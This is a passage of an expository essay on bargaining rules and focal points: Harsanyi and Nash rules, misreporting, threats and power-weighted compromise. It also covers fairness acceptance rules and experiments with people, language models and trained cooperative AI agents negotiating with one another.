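His objection applies to someone judging on behalf of the group. Ann and Ben are judging for themselves, and each has a good reason to sign by their own standards. A spurious agreement can therefore work as a focal point beforehand, even if an impartial adviser would see no gain in it.

Differing probabilities break the link between unanimity and adding up utilities. Harsanyi's theorem derived a weighted sum from respect for unanimous preferences, but it assumed that everyone used the same probabilities. In a 1995 paper, Mongin let individuals have their own probabilities and utilities, and asked whether a group could respect unanimity and still be rational in the same sense as its members. He found that when the members differ enough, a group that follows every unanimous strict preference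 must adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. Under Harsanyi's stronger version of unanimity, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent, no such group preference exists.

In the rain example, a perfect altruist with any single forecast is indifferent between the weather agreement and drawing lots, while Ann and Ben both prefer the agreement. So he cannot both respect their unanimous preference and stick to one set of beliefs. Mongin considered requiring respect for unanimity only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values. This avoids the impossibility, but he thought the requirement was still too strong, because people can agree about a probability and all be wrong because they lack each other's evidence, as in the urn example.

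### Weight for the better forecaster

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) asked how a shared agent should act if its owners want a Pareto-optimal policy and each owner judges the policy by their own beliefs. They had in mind companies or nations that might share an AI system rather than race to build separate ones.

In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. With fixed equal weights, the robot always cuts the cake in half, because this gives a total value of 40 rather than 30, and each of them gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, so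 both prefer this policy. Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights can produce it, and that any fixed weights leave at least one of them expecting less.

Their general result gives the weights that an efficient policy must use. If Alice starts with weight w, then after the robot has observed some evidence her weight is

w × (the probability Alice gave to that evidence),

and Bob's changes in the same way. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's interests now count nine times as much as Bob's. The robot compares 0.9 × 30 = 27 for giving her the whole cake with 20 for cutting it in half, so she gets it all. The effect builds up quickly. If Ann gives rain a 90 per cent chance every day, Ben gives it 10 per cent and it rains three days running, her weight becomes 729 times his. When the parties have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor and the fixed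 weights of Harsanyi's formula return.

Whatever the colour of the cake, the bet lowers the total that Alice and Bob actually receive, because one gets 30 and the other nothing when they could have had 20 each. If they were really perfect altruists, both would refuse the bet, since either could see this without knowing the colour. The bet attracts people who use the altruistic procedure to settle a dispute but still care about their own share, and the proposal to use perfect altruism as a focal point was meant for such people.

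If the parties keep the weights equal, they give up a deal that both prefer. If they let the weights shift, the weights are equal only at the start, and parties who start with equal weights a day later will follow a different policy. The total rule also loses an advantage it had in Myerson's work, where it gave the same result before and after the parties learned the facts. Alice and Bob each expect 27 if they apply the rule to their expectations before seeing the cake, but each get 20 if they wait until they have seen it.

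If the weights shift, each party also needs to know what the others believed at the start. Critch and Russell assume that these initial beliefs are common knowledge, which is reasonable for owners who have discussed their robot at length but not for civilisations that have never met.

Ann and Ben could instead agree on a forecast along with the weights, for instance whatever the weather service predicts. They would then get the same instruction, and neither would be betting against the other. But they would need a source that both expected to use before they knew whom it favoured. The weather service is such a source for weather, but there is often none for disputes over whether a new law will raise employment or whether a rival will attack.

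## Whether the parties would accept the result and keep to it

Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed on the units and the forecasts, and P has the greatest total. Ben can still refuse P, or agree to it and back out later. He can also try to prevent this result by misdescribing what he wants. Ann has the same options when the total favours Ben.

### What a party could get by refusing

P and disagreement are both worth 0 to Ben, so he loses nothing by refusing P. If reaching an agreement takes any time or effort, he does better not to take part.

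The alternative to an agreement is often a fight. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, considers factions that compete for control of the future but could compromise instead. A faction with an even chance of winning everything will accept a compromise only if it is worth at least half as much to it as victory. If Ann and Ben had even chances in a fight over who chooses the plan, fighting would be worth 5 to Ann and 2 to Ben. Both prefer Q to fighting, but Ben would rather fight than accept P.

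Ann and Ben could choose the agreement with the greatest total among those that neither would refuse. That is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of Q and a one-third chance of P, worth 7.33 to Ann and exactly 2 to Ben. Moving from Q towards P gains Ann 4/3 of a point for each point Ben loses, so the total keeps rising until Ben expects no more from the agreement than from fighting. If he thinks his chance of winning is 55 per cent, he expects 2.2 from fighting and refuses.

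Ann might offer Ben money to accept P, but this can backfire if Ben regards his cause as sacred. Tomasik notes that offers of money seem to make people less willing to give up a sacred value, although people may trade one sacred value for another.

Some parties would refuse any even split. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants to turn all available matter into one happy brain and values the brain by the square of its size. Half the matter is worth only a quarter as much to this agent as all of it, so the agent prefers a 50% chance of getting everything. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

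### Claiming to want it more

The total rule depends on how much each party wants each plan, and the parties report this themselves. If Ben reports that R is worth 11 to him instead of 4, R has the greatest total. Ann can respond by reporting that P is worth 15 to her, and neither has a reason to stop raising the numbers.

The 0–1 scale limits this, because nobody's best option can count for more than 1, but people can still misreport how much they value the options between their best and worst. Suppose a fourth plan, T, is worth 4 to Ann and 3.5 to Ben. If both report honestly, the totals on the 0–1 scale are 1 for P, 1.35 for Q, 1.275 for T and 1 for R, so Q wins. If Ben claims that Q is worth only 2.4 to him, its total falls to 1.2, so T wins and Ben gains half a point.

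Ann can protect herself by claiming that T is worth nothing to her. If both exaggerate as much as they can, Ann reports that Q is as good as P and T as bad as R, while Ben reports that Q is as bad as P and T as good as R. Every plan then has a total of 1. If they draw lots among the four, Ann expects 5 and Ben about 2.63, so both do worse than if they had been honest.

Bargaining rules have the same weakness. *Lying in negotiations* gives a short proof. If Ben knows what Ann wants and she reports it honestly, he can get any agreement the rule would pick for Ann and some other possible partner by claiming that partner's preferences. Under the Nash rule, he could claim that he would lose 4 points from Q and 10 from P. The rule would then pick R with probability 3/4 and Q with probability 1/4. Ben would really get 3.75 instead of 3, and Ann would get 1.5 instead of 6. Armstrong (2013) argues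 in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that giving the parties a default point does not solve the problem.

Picking a party at random and letting it choose the plan does resist lying. But this gives Ann an expected 5 and Ben an expected 2, and both would be better off with Q. *Lying in negotiations* suggests that variants of this procedure may be the only ones that liars can't exploit, and that the more a rule lets the parties gain from trade, the more a liar can take.

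Payments can help if the parties value money in the same way. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the parties choose the plan with the highest total reported value, and each pays for the loss that its own report causes the others. If the points are dollars, Ben would get R, worth $4 to him, without Ann's report. Her report changes the plan to P, which is worth nothing to him, so she pays $4. Ben's report doesn't change the plan, so he pays nothing. If he claimed that R was worth $11, he would get R but have to pay $10 for Ann's loss. Each party does best to report honestly, whatever the other reports.

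Ann's $4 cannot go to Ben, though. If it did, he could claim that R was worth $9 and collect $9 from her. The money has to leave the bargain, so Ann ends up with $6 and Ben with nothing, and he still has no reason to take part.

Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a similar conflict arises whenever a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation and can't be sure that a sale would benefit both. Unless an outsider contributes money, no procedure can make honesty in both parties' interest, leave both willing to take part, and produce a sale whenever the buyer values the goods more than the seller does.

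*Lying in negotiations* also lists some less exact remedies. A party can study the other's history, or its code if the other is a program. The party can also hide its own preferences so that a liar doesn't know which lie to tell, or deal with many partners, since a lie that works on one may fail on another. Reputation helps when people bargain repeatedly. Parties who adopt the procedure only as a focal point need such remedies, whereas sincere altruists would not, because they want the plan that really has the greatest total.

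### Compromise between unequal powers

Tomasik thinks compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", because a faction that expects to win will not accept terms that ignore its strength. In his main example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists are racing to build the AI system that will control the future. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while the animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0.

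The welfarists and the ecologists could compromise by removing mainly the animals the ecologists care about least. For illustration, Tomasik supposes that if the compromise is worth w to the welfarists, it can be worth up to 100 − w²/100 to the ecologists. The combined value is greatest when the welfarists get 50 and the ecologists get 75.

If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, they expect 80 from it, so they refuse the greatest total, which would give them less. The Nash rule, starting from what each side expects from the race, gives the welfarists about 33 and the ecologists about 89, so both gain. One side would lose by accepting the greatest total if the ecologists' chance of winning was below 50 per cent or above 75 per cent.

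The factions could instead weight the sum by their power. Tomasik considers one faction that wants paperclips and another, half as powerful, that wants staples. Sharing resources in proportion to power would give two-thirds of them to paperclips. But maximising a sum that counts paperclips double would put everything into paperclips, because each unit of resources used for paperclips would add twice as much to the sum as a unit used for staples.

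Power also depends on more than the chance of winning a fight. If the staple faction can design staples with room for paperclips inside, it can demand more than a third of the resources in return for adding the paperclips.

An altruist can object that being stronger doesn't give a party a better moral claim. Tomasik accepts that power-weighted compromises conflict with common ideas of fairness, and that a faction's own values may count everyone equally. But if the ecologists don't already care about equal weight, the objection gives them no reason to accept 75 when they expect 80 from the race.

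### Threats

A party can also gain by making disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose Ann finds a way to hurt Ben if they fail to agree, without hurting herself. Under the Nash rule, she gets P if the threat is large enough.

| What Ben gets without an agreement | Ann's gain under the Nash rule | Ben's gain under the Nash rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 |
| −4 | 7.67 | 1.75 |
| −7.5 | 10 | 0 |

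(Both gains are in the original points, measured from 0.) The total rule picks P in every case, so Ann can't change its choice by threatening Ben. This gives the parties one less reason to look for ways to hurt each other.

Ben still has to decide whether to accept P, and a threat can affect that decision. If Ann threatens to leave him at −1, he prefers P to disagreement. Threats also help the party making them if the parties look for the greatest total among agreements that neither would refuse. Ben got 2 when he expected 2 from a fight, but if Ann can lower what he expects to 0, she gets P.

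*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* examines the problem for parties who can pay each other. It starts from the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value, a rule under which the parties do whatever produces the most money in total. Each party then receives what it would have got in a contest where each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, plus half of what they jointly gain by avoiding that contest.

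Suppose Ann builds a button that would cost Ben $1,000 and wouldn't affect her. In the contest she would press it, so leaving it alone saves $1,000. The rule gives her half of that, so Ben has to pay her $500. The rule therefore rewards her for building the button, even though she never has to press it.

The proposed remedy is to replace the contest with what each party would do in its own interest if the talks failed. More precisely, the disagreement point should be a correlated equilibrium, in which the parties act, perhaps guided by a shared random signal, so that neither would gain by doing something else. If pressing the button cost Ann even a dollar, she would not press it once the talks had failed, so her threat would not count and Ben would pay nothing.

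The proposal leaves two problems open. There are often many correlated equilibria, some better for Ann and others better for Ben, so Ann and Ben would need another focal point to choose one. With more than two parties, it is unclear what a subgroup could get on its own, because that depends on whether the others cooperate or fight one another.

Threats that an agent can carry out at no loss to itself are a further problem. If Ann doesn't care whether she presses the button, pressing it is consistent with her own interest, and the threat may count after all. A commenter also pointed out that an agent may do best by choosing its whole policy in advance, including carrying out threats even at a loss to itself if bargaining fails. Ben could not then dismiss such a threat as a bluff.

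### Tossing the coin again

Ben had a better reason to accept P when a coin toss would decide which of them took Ann's position. In *Natural Justice*, Binmore asks what happens after the coin lands. Under the total rule, the loser has 0 and would expect 5 from another toss, so he wants to toss again.

Binmore doesn't think that having agreed to the first toss is enough to bind the loser to it, especially if he agreed only in a thought experiment. Someone outside the bargain, such as a government, would have to enforce the result. Binmore thinks Harsanyi was right to expect the total rule when there is such an enforcer, but otherwise expects an egalitarian agreement, with gains measured by whatever standard of comparison the society has developed.

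Under the Nash rule, the loser gets 3 and would expect 4.5 from another toss, so he also wants to toss again. Under the equal-gains rule, both get 3.43 however the coin lands, so neither has a reason to toss again. But each could have expected 5, so they give up a lot for an agreement that needs no enforcer. Both utilitarian and egalitarian rules passed Myerson's weaker test about timing. On Binmore's argument, the choice between them depends on whether anyone can enforce the result.

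Ann could refuse another toss, because she has 10 and would expect only 5 from it. Binmore's argument works best if people really use the veil of ignorance to settle disputes about fairness and anyone can appeal to it at any time. An agreement then lasts only if nobody would gain by appealing.

Rawls objects to the total rule on similar grounds in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His choosers behind the veil know that their agreement will be final, so they shouldn't agree to anything they might find too hard to keep. He calls the difficulty of keeping an agreement the strains of commitment. The total rule might require someone who turned out to be Ben to accept worse prospects for his whole life because others gained more than he lost, and Rawls thought this was too much to ask. Unlike Binmore, he assumes that people have a sense of justice and will try to keep fair agreements.

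Ann may reply that the equal-gains rule puts a strain on her too. She gets 6.57 points less than under P, while Ben gets only 3.43 more. Rawls could answer that she is still no worse off than Ben. That should matter to her if she compares her position with his, but if she compares it with what she could have had, she gives up more under the equal-gains rule than Ben would under P.

Repeated dealings can sometimes replace an outside enforcer. Suppose Ann and Ben face the three plans repeatedly, and a coin toss decides their positions each time. They use the total rule, but if either refuses a bad result, they switch permanently to the Nash rule. The loser gains 3 points now by refusing P and getting Q, but gives up an average of half a point in every later round. The loser therefore does better to refuse unless the expected number of later rounds is at least six, which requires at least a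 6/7 chance after each round that another will follow.

Some agreements are between parties who will bargain only once. Tomasik warns that once a faction wins control of the future, no opponent can hold it to its promises. Inspecting distant galaxies would also be difficult, since the inhabitants could destroy the inspectors. He suggests giving each galaxy a balance of factions that could keep one another in check. Even then, the agents' values might change over billions of years, and they might stop caring about the original bargain.

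### A model in which the total rule lasts

Bruner (2018), in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms*, reaches a conclusion more favourable to the total rule. He imagines a population whose members meet in pairs to divide resources. Each member uses one of the four rules from the three-plan example, and rules whose users earn more become more common. Each member of a pair is equally likely to be in either position.

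If the parties' rules conflict, they use a procedure like van Damme's, in which they discard the most one-sided agreements and apply their rules again. If they still don't agree, they get nothing.

The three plans show how this works if the points stand for amounts of a resource. The table gives the average payoff to someone using the rule on the left when they meet someone using the rule at the top.

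| | Total | Nash | Equal-gains | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Nash** | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| **Equal-gains** | 0 | 0 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 5 | 4.5 | 3.43 | 4.57 |

As in van Damme's game, people who use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gradually give way to the others. People who use the other three rules never change their demands, so they get nothing when their rules conflict.

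Suppose everyone uses the Nash rule and a few people switch to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The switchers do as well as everyone else against Nash users and slightly better against one another, so their rule can spread. Once it has, the total rule can start to spread, because its users get 5 against Kalai–Smorodinsky users, who get only 4.57 against one another.

Bruner proves that the total rule is at least neutrally stable for every collection of bargaining problems his model allows, so a small group using another rule can never do better than the people already using the total rule. For each of the other three rules, such a group can do better in some problems.

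This result depends on people being equally likely to be in either position. A person's average payoff is then half the total, so the total rule gives the highest average. If some people were always in Ben's position, they would get nothing from it and have no reason to adopt it.

The stability of a rule also depends on how people resolve conflicts between rules. Bruner shows that if two people got nothing whenever their rules disagreed, all four rules would be at least neutrally stable, so a population could keep whichever rule it started with. Bruner also measures payoffs in resources to give everyone a common unit, which leaves open how people would compare their utilities.

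In a second model, Bruner considers bargainers like Gauthier's, who follow their preferred rule with like-minded people and otherwise do the best they can for themselves. Because these bargainers give way, people who insist on the total rule can displace them. Bruner suggests that if both sides are flexible, they may settle on the Nash agreement. The total rule could then spread where the Nash agreement has a higher average payoff than the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement, but in the three plans it does not. He calls his models exploratory.

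Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost-minimization problems*, asks which bargaining outcomes a society can sustain most easily when agents can impose an outcome that breaks a social norm, but only at a cost. The answer depends on the technology available to the agents, and may be the Nash rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, an equal split of money or something else.

### When the parties disagree about what is fair

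Parties without an established rule may have different ideas of a fair agreement. If Ben accepts less than he thinks is fair, others have a reason to offer him less. But if he always refuses, he loses many agreements that would have benefited him. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, a 2013 post, Yudkowsky proposes accepting unfair terms only if the other side also does worse than it would have under fair ones.

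Suppose Ann thinks it is fair for both to get 12, while Ben thinks it is fair for her to get 11 and him 13. Each gets 8 if they don't cooperate. If Ann accepted Ben's terms, she would reward him for having an idea of fairness that favours him. But both could accept 10 for Ann and 11 for Ben. Each would then get 1 less than on the other's terms, so neither gains by holding out for a larger share.

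Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016) applies this idea to a game in which a proposer offers a responder part of $10. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who thinks $5 is fair accepts any offer of $5 or more. She accepts a lower offer with a probability that leaves the proposer expecting slightly less than $5, so he does better to offer an even split. For example, if he offers $4, he would keep $6, so she accepts with a probability just under 5/6.

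| Offer | Approximate chance that she accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Expected loss from refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $4 | 83% | just under $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 71% | just under $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $2 | 62% | just under $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $1 | 56% | just under $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The responder always has some chance of accepting, so an honest disagreement about fairness can still end in a deal. But the responder rejects an offer of $4 slightly more than one time in six, although both parties would have gained from it. Yudkowsky accepts this loss because Armstrong had argued that no bargaining rule can both reach the Pareto frontier and remove the incentive to lie.

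Such losses could be severe. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that incompatible demands between early artificial general intelligences (AI systems with broad human-level abilities) could lead to war between great powers.

The same approach can protect people from the commitments that Schelling described. If a designer builds a responder that refuses anything below $9, the proposer should offer it $9 no more than about 55 per cent of the time. The responder then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so the designer gains nothing by making it stubborn.

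This works only if the other side can predict how its behaviour will affect the response. A responder who refuses $4 from a proposer who knows nothing about her policy just loses $4. The proposer also mustn't have an easy alternative, because if he can make the same offer to someone else after each refusal, he loses little by offering $4. Yudkowsky therefore says a party must consider the other side's alternatives when deciding which unfair terms to accept.

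In the discussion of the 2013 post, Armstrong suggested giving each party what the other thinks is its fair share. Ann would then get 11 and Ben 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But Ann could then understate Ben's fair share and lower his payoff without affecting her own. Commenters thought a small penalty for unfair demands would deter this.

*Cooperative Oracles* formalizes Yudkowsky's idea. Each party identifies the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, and they choose a Pareto-optimal outcome from those that all of them accept. In one example, two players could each get 1 by cooperating fully, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which a player's own payoff falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives them about 0.77 each.

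These methods work poorly for Ann and Ben if Ann thinks P is fair and Ben thinks Q is. If Ann proposes P, Ben can accept with a probability just under 6/10, so that she expects less than the 6 she would get from Q. If Ben proposes Q, Ann should accept with a probability low enough that he expects no more than she thinks is fair. P gives him 0, so she must always refuse. If she instead thought the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement was fair, which gives him 2.61, she could accept Q about 87 per cent of the time.

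## What people and AI systems settle on in experiments

Whether Ann and Ben reach an agreement depends on which terms each thinks are fair and on what each expects the other to think. Researchers have studied this with people who bargain for themselves, people who judge between others, and AI systems. Participants choose the greatest total much more often in some of these experiments than in others, often because of what they know or what the experimenters ask them to do.

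### Knowing what the other side could win

In 1979 Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf reported an experiment that separated utility from money. Pairs of players bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a cash prize. The two players' prizes could differ, and neither won anything if they failed to agree. Because a player either wins his prize or doesn't, his utility depends only on his chance of winning. The Nash rule therefore gives each player half the tickets, whatever the prizes are. Players who knew only their own prize mostly agreed on an equal split. When both knew that the prizes were unequal, agreements shifted towards giving more tickets to the player with the smaller prize, which brought their expected winnings closer together.

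In 1982 Roth and Keith Murnighan used prizes of $20 and $5 and varied which players knew both amounts.

| Division of the tickets | $20 player expects | $5 player expects | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the $20 player | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| 50 each | $10 | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| 20 to the $20 player, 80 to the $5 player | $4 | $4 | $8 |

If the $5 player didn't know about the larger prize, agreements clustered around 50 tickets each. If he did know, they clustered around both that split and the one worth $4 to each player, because he could argue for equal money and the other player could argue for equal tickets. Disagreement was also more common when the players were unsure what the other knew.

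Players need to know both prizes to find the division with the greatest total in dollars. When they learned both prizes, equal money became a rival to equal tickets, but the greatest total did not become a focal point. That isn't surprising, since it would have left the $5 player with nothing. Adding up the players' gains on the 0–1 scale doesn't single out a division either, because a ticket is worth the same to both players and every division has the same total.

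### When equality costs money

Fabio Galeotti, Maria Montero and Anders Poulsen found more support for the greatest total in a 2019 study of how people bargain when equal earnings mean a smaller total. Their participants avoided an equal outcome if another would have paid both players more. Many pairs also chose an unequal outcome with a greater total over an equal, Pareto-efficient one. They did so more often when the unequal outcomes paid one player even more, although this widened the gap between the two.

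The payoffs were in money, so these players avoided most of the disputes about scales that Ann and Ben face. The study also found that adding an option could push people towards a compromise, contrary to Nash's condition that removing unchosen options should not change the outcome.

Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2008 that even a small conflict of interest can weaken a focal point. Two players each chose X or Y without communicating and earned money only if they matched. When matching paid both players $5 either way, X stood out, and roughly two-thirds of randomly formed pairs would have matched. When one player got ten cents more for matching on X and the other got ten cents more for matching on Y, fewer than half would have matched, a lower rate than if they had chosen by tossing coins.

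Schelling's heads-or-tails players had a larger conflict of interest, with prizes of $3 and $2, but a random pair of them would still have matched about 58 per cent of the time. So a larger conflict doesn't always reduce coordination more than a small one. In both games, however, the two matching outcomes had the same total payoff. These experiments test whether a prominent label can help players coordinate despite a conflict of interest, and a greater total might help them more or less than a label does.

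### Judging a compromise between other people

People who bargain for themselves may reject the option with the greatest total just because they would lose something. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) removed that motive by asking people to judge between other groups. Levine also helped develop resource-rational contractualism, which predicts that people will favour a bargain.

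The researchers recruited adults in the United States online and screened them with a test on reading charts. Participants imagined that a local health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. Each proposal gave each group 1, 51 or 101 units of something good, such as dollars off a medical visit or extra years of life. In one problem, one proposal gave the groups 1, 101 and 101 units, and another gave each group 51. The first has the greater sum (203 against 153), but the second has the greater product (132,651 against 10,201).

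The researchers picked 18 problems in which the proposal with the largest sum differed from the one with the largest product, and asked which proposal was the best compromise. Participants who saw only the numbers chose the proposal with the largest product in 54 per cent of their answers and the one with the largest sum in 17 per cent. With charts, participants chose the largest product in 67 to 76 per cent of answers and the largest sum in 11 to 18 per cent. One chart showed each proposal's sum as an area, so the largest sum filled the most space, but people who saw it still favoured the largest product.

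The word "compromise" may have influenced these answers because it suggests something between the groups' favourites. People might have answered differently if the researchers had asked which proposal did the most good. The participants also had nothing at stake and no reason to predict anyone else's answer, so the study measures which terms people approve of, not which terms they expect others to choose.

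It is also unclear whether people were approximating a bargain or just disliked inequality. The researchers compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for unequal outcomes. For most sizes of penalty, people preferred the product's proposal where the two rules disagreed. But with a penalty weight of 0.2 or 0.3, the rules never disagreed on the problems in this comparison. At 0.3, for example, the penalized sum takes 70 per cent of the average outcome and subtracts 30 per cent of the average gap between groups, so the proposal of 1, 101 and 101 scores about 27.4 and the proposal of 51 for each group scores 35.7. An altruist with a moderate dislike of inequality would therefore have given the same answers as someone applying the Nash rule, although a perfect altruist who only adds up outcomes would not have.

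Moore and colleagues also found that the sum and the product led to different choices in about 17 per cent of problems with outcomes drawn at random from 1 to 101, and in 15 per cent of the cases in a large collection of everyday moral dilemmas. In two other collections the figure was about 1 per cent or less. Parties may therefore often agree on a decision even when they disagree about which rule to use.

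Moore and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment that compared people's responses to the two rules, a 1993 study of focal points by Ken Binmore and three co-authors. Binmore's team tried to steer bargainers towards the outcomes that different rules select, and found it harder to steer them to the one with the greatest total. The experiment is more direct evidence about focal points than a survey is, because the participants had to reach an agreement with someone.

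### Language models as judges of compromise

Moore and colleagues gave the same kind of problem to five language models, all from early 2024 or earlier. The table compares them with the people who saw no charts. Its last column covers problems in which the sum and the product favoured the same proposal. A random guess would be right on a third of these.

| | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the proposal that both rules favoured |
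|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 0% | 40% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93% | 0% | 45% |
| Claude 2.1 | 94% | 0% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 1% | 30% |
| davinci-002 | 28% | 39% | 20% |

In *Perceptions of Compromise*, a one-page summary of the study, Moore, Levine and Choi (2024) conclude that people and the more capable models both prefer the bargain. The last column makes this doubtful for the models. A model that even roughly multiplied the outcomes should have found the proposal that both rules favoured, but GPT-4 did so only slightly more often than chance.

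People who saw no charts did little better, but with charts they found that proposal in 64 to 76 per cent of answers. GPT-4 reached 65 per cent when the researchers explained in words how to calculate the product, and stayed at 45 per cent when they explained the sum. It could do both calculations when asked directly, so arithmetic wasn't the main problem.

The models may have been following a simpler rule, such as preferring an even split. In one problem, giving the groups 101, 1 and 1 had the same total as giving them 1, 51 and 51. Claude 2.1 chose the second because it balanced the outcomes more evenly. A model that preferred even splits would often choose the same proposal as the product rule when the two rules disagree, without imagining any bargain.

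### Choosing without knowing one's position

Some experiments put people in something like the position of Harsanyi's observer. In 1987 Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey asked small groups of students to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew what income each would get. The groups could maximise the average income, maximise the lowest income as Rawls recommends, or maximise the average while either guaranteeing a minimum or limiting the gap between rich and poor. Most groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and Rawls's principle had very little support.

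Moore and colleagues cite this work alongside an experiment by Bruner, whose participants preferred the greatest total to the best result for the worst-off person. The comparison is fair but limited, because a guaranteed minimum can change the decision. Among the three plans for Ann and Ben, a minimum of even 1 point rules out P and leaves Q.

In 2019 Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found that reasoning behind a veil of ignorance made people more utilitarian. Across seven experiments with 6,261 participants, some first considered what they would want if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be, then judged the same dilemma in its ordinary form. They were more likely than the other participants to favour saving the greater number, and to give real money to the more effective of two charities.

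Laura Weidinger and co-authors reached a different result in 2023, in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants did a group task in which some positions were more productive than others, and chose one of two principles for an AI assistant, either helping the group produce as much as possible or helping whoever was worst off. People who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose helping the worst-off.

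Differences in the stakes can explain much of this. In the footbridge case, either one person will die or five will. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the one dies and a 1/6 chance if the five do. The worst position is death either way, so someone who considers only that position has no reason to object to saving five. In Weidinger's task, how well the worst-off person did depended on the principle chosen, so protecting that person conflicted with maximizing the total. The same conflict arises with income, but there the groups could also choose a principle that combined the two aims.

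Two parties who agree to reason behind a veil of ignorance can therefore still expect different answers if they have different kinds of problem in mind. If each person has the same amount at stake and only the number of people differs, both parties may expect to choose the option with the greatest total benefit. If one party could end up with nothing, as Ben does under P, the income experiments suggest that they would first look for a guaranteed minimum for each party.

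### AI agents that follow different impartial rules

In experiments with AI systems, researchers can decide which rule each party follows. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, trained simple agents by trial and error and then paired agents that had trained separately. They did this to model negotiating systems that companies build independently and that first meet after deployment.

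In one of their games, two agents repeatedly choose B or S and earn nothing in a round unless they match. Suppose matching on B pays them 4 and 1, and matching on S pays 2 each. The total rule picks B, and the equal-gains rule picks S. The Nash rule picks a coin toss between matching on B and matching on S, which pays them 3 and 1.5 on average. If one agent always follows the total rule and the other always follows the equal-gains rule, they never match and both earn nothing, even though both rules are impartial.

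In another game, agents move around a grid and collect coins. Some coins pay off only if both agents take them together, and these benefit one agent more than the other. The agents' combined payoff is greatest if they take only these coins. An agent trained to limit inequality will also expect the one who benefits less to take some coins alone. The other agent may mistake this for cheating, and in the experiments some agents punished partners that followed a different impartial rule.

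Separately trained agents usually cooperated in games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if both had learned the same rule, and much worse if they had learned different rules. The comparison was less clean for one learning method in the coin game, because nearly all the agents favoured equality and the researchers classed the ones that came slightly closer to the greatest total payoff as utilitarian.

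Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could follow more than one rule. If such an agent notices that its partner is following another impartial rule, it picks again from its own list of rules instead of punishing the partner. In the B-or-S game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no rule in common. Yudkowsky's acceptance rule rests on a similar idea, that parties with different views of fairness can look for terms both will accept. But an agent that accepts either the total rule or the equality rule will end up following the equality rule whenever its partner accepts only that one, so a designer gains by building an agent with a short list.

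The researchers prove that some loss is unavoidable for agents that can't be exploited. Suppose each rule's outcome is an equilibrium, so neither agent can gain by departing from it alone. In the example, an agent that follows the total rule can average at most 2 a round against one that follows the equality rule. If it could get more, it would also have gained by departing from the equality rule's outcome, which pays it 2. By the same reasoning, the second agent can average at most 1, its payoff under the total rule. They could have had 4 and 1 if both had followed the total rule, or 2 and 2 if both had followed the equality rule. An agent that exceeds these limits against partners with other rules must give up equilibrium play, and some partner can then exploit it.

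These agents knew each other's rewards exactly, so they had no dispute about units and no opportunity to lie. They still needed to follow the same rule, or at least have one in common.

### Language models with private goals

Language models learn from similar collections of human text, so separately built models may share ideas about fairness, which could help them find a focal point. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested pairs drawn from three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, in 720 negotiation games.

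Each pair of models shared one supply of resources, which each model used to complete its own projects. A project might need 3 units of wood and 2 of stone and be worth 50 points. Neither model could see the other's projects. In each of four rounds, the models sent up to five messages each and then made their purchases separately. If their combined requests exceeded the supply, both earned nothing. The researchers used only problems that every model could solve alone when it had all the information.

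In the games with the most conflict, the most a pair could earn together was about half the sum of their individual maximums. In the games with no conflict, both players could earn their maximum at once. The table gives joint earnings as a share of the greatest possible total, and the share of rounds in which a pair reached that total.

| Pair | Share of greatest total, most conflict | Rounds at greatest total, most conflict | Rounds at greatest total, no conflict |
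|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5 mini | 68.2% | 38.4% | 86.9% |
| Two copies of Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7% | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| Two copies of Qwen 3.5 Flash | 56.8% | 32.5% | 43.8% |
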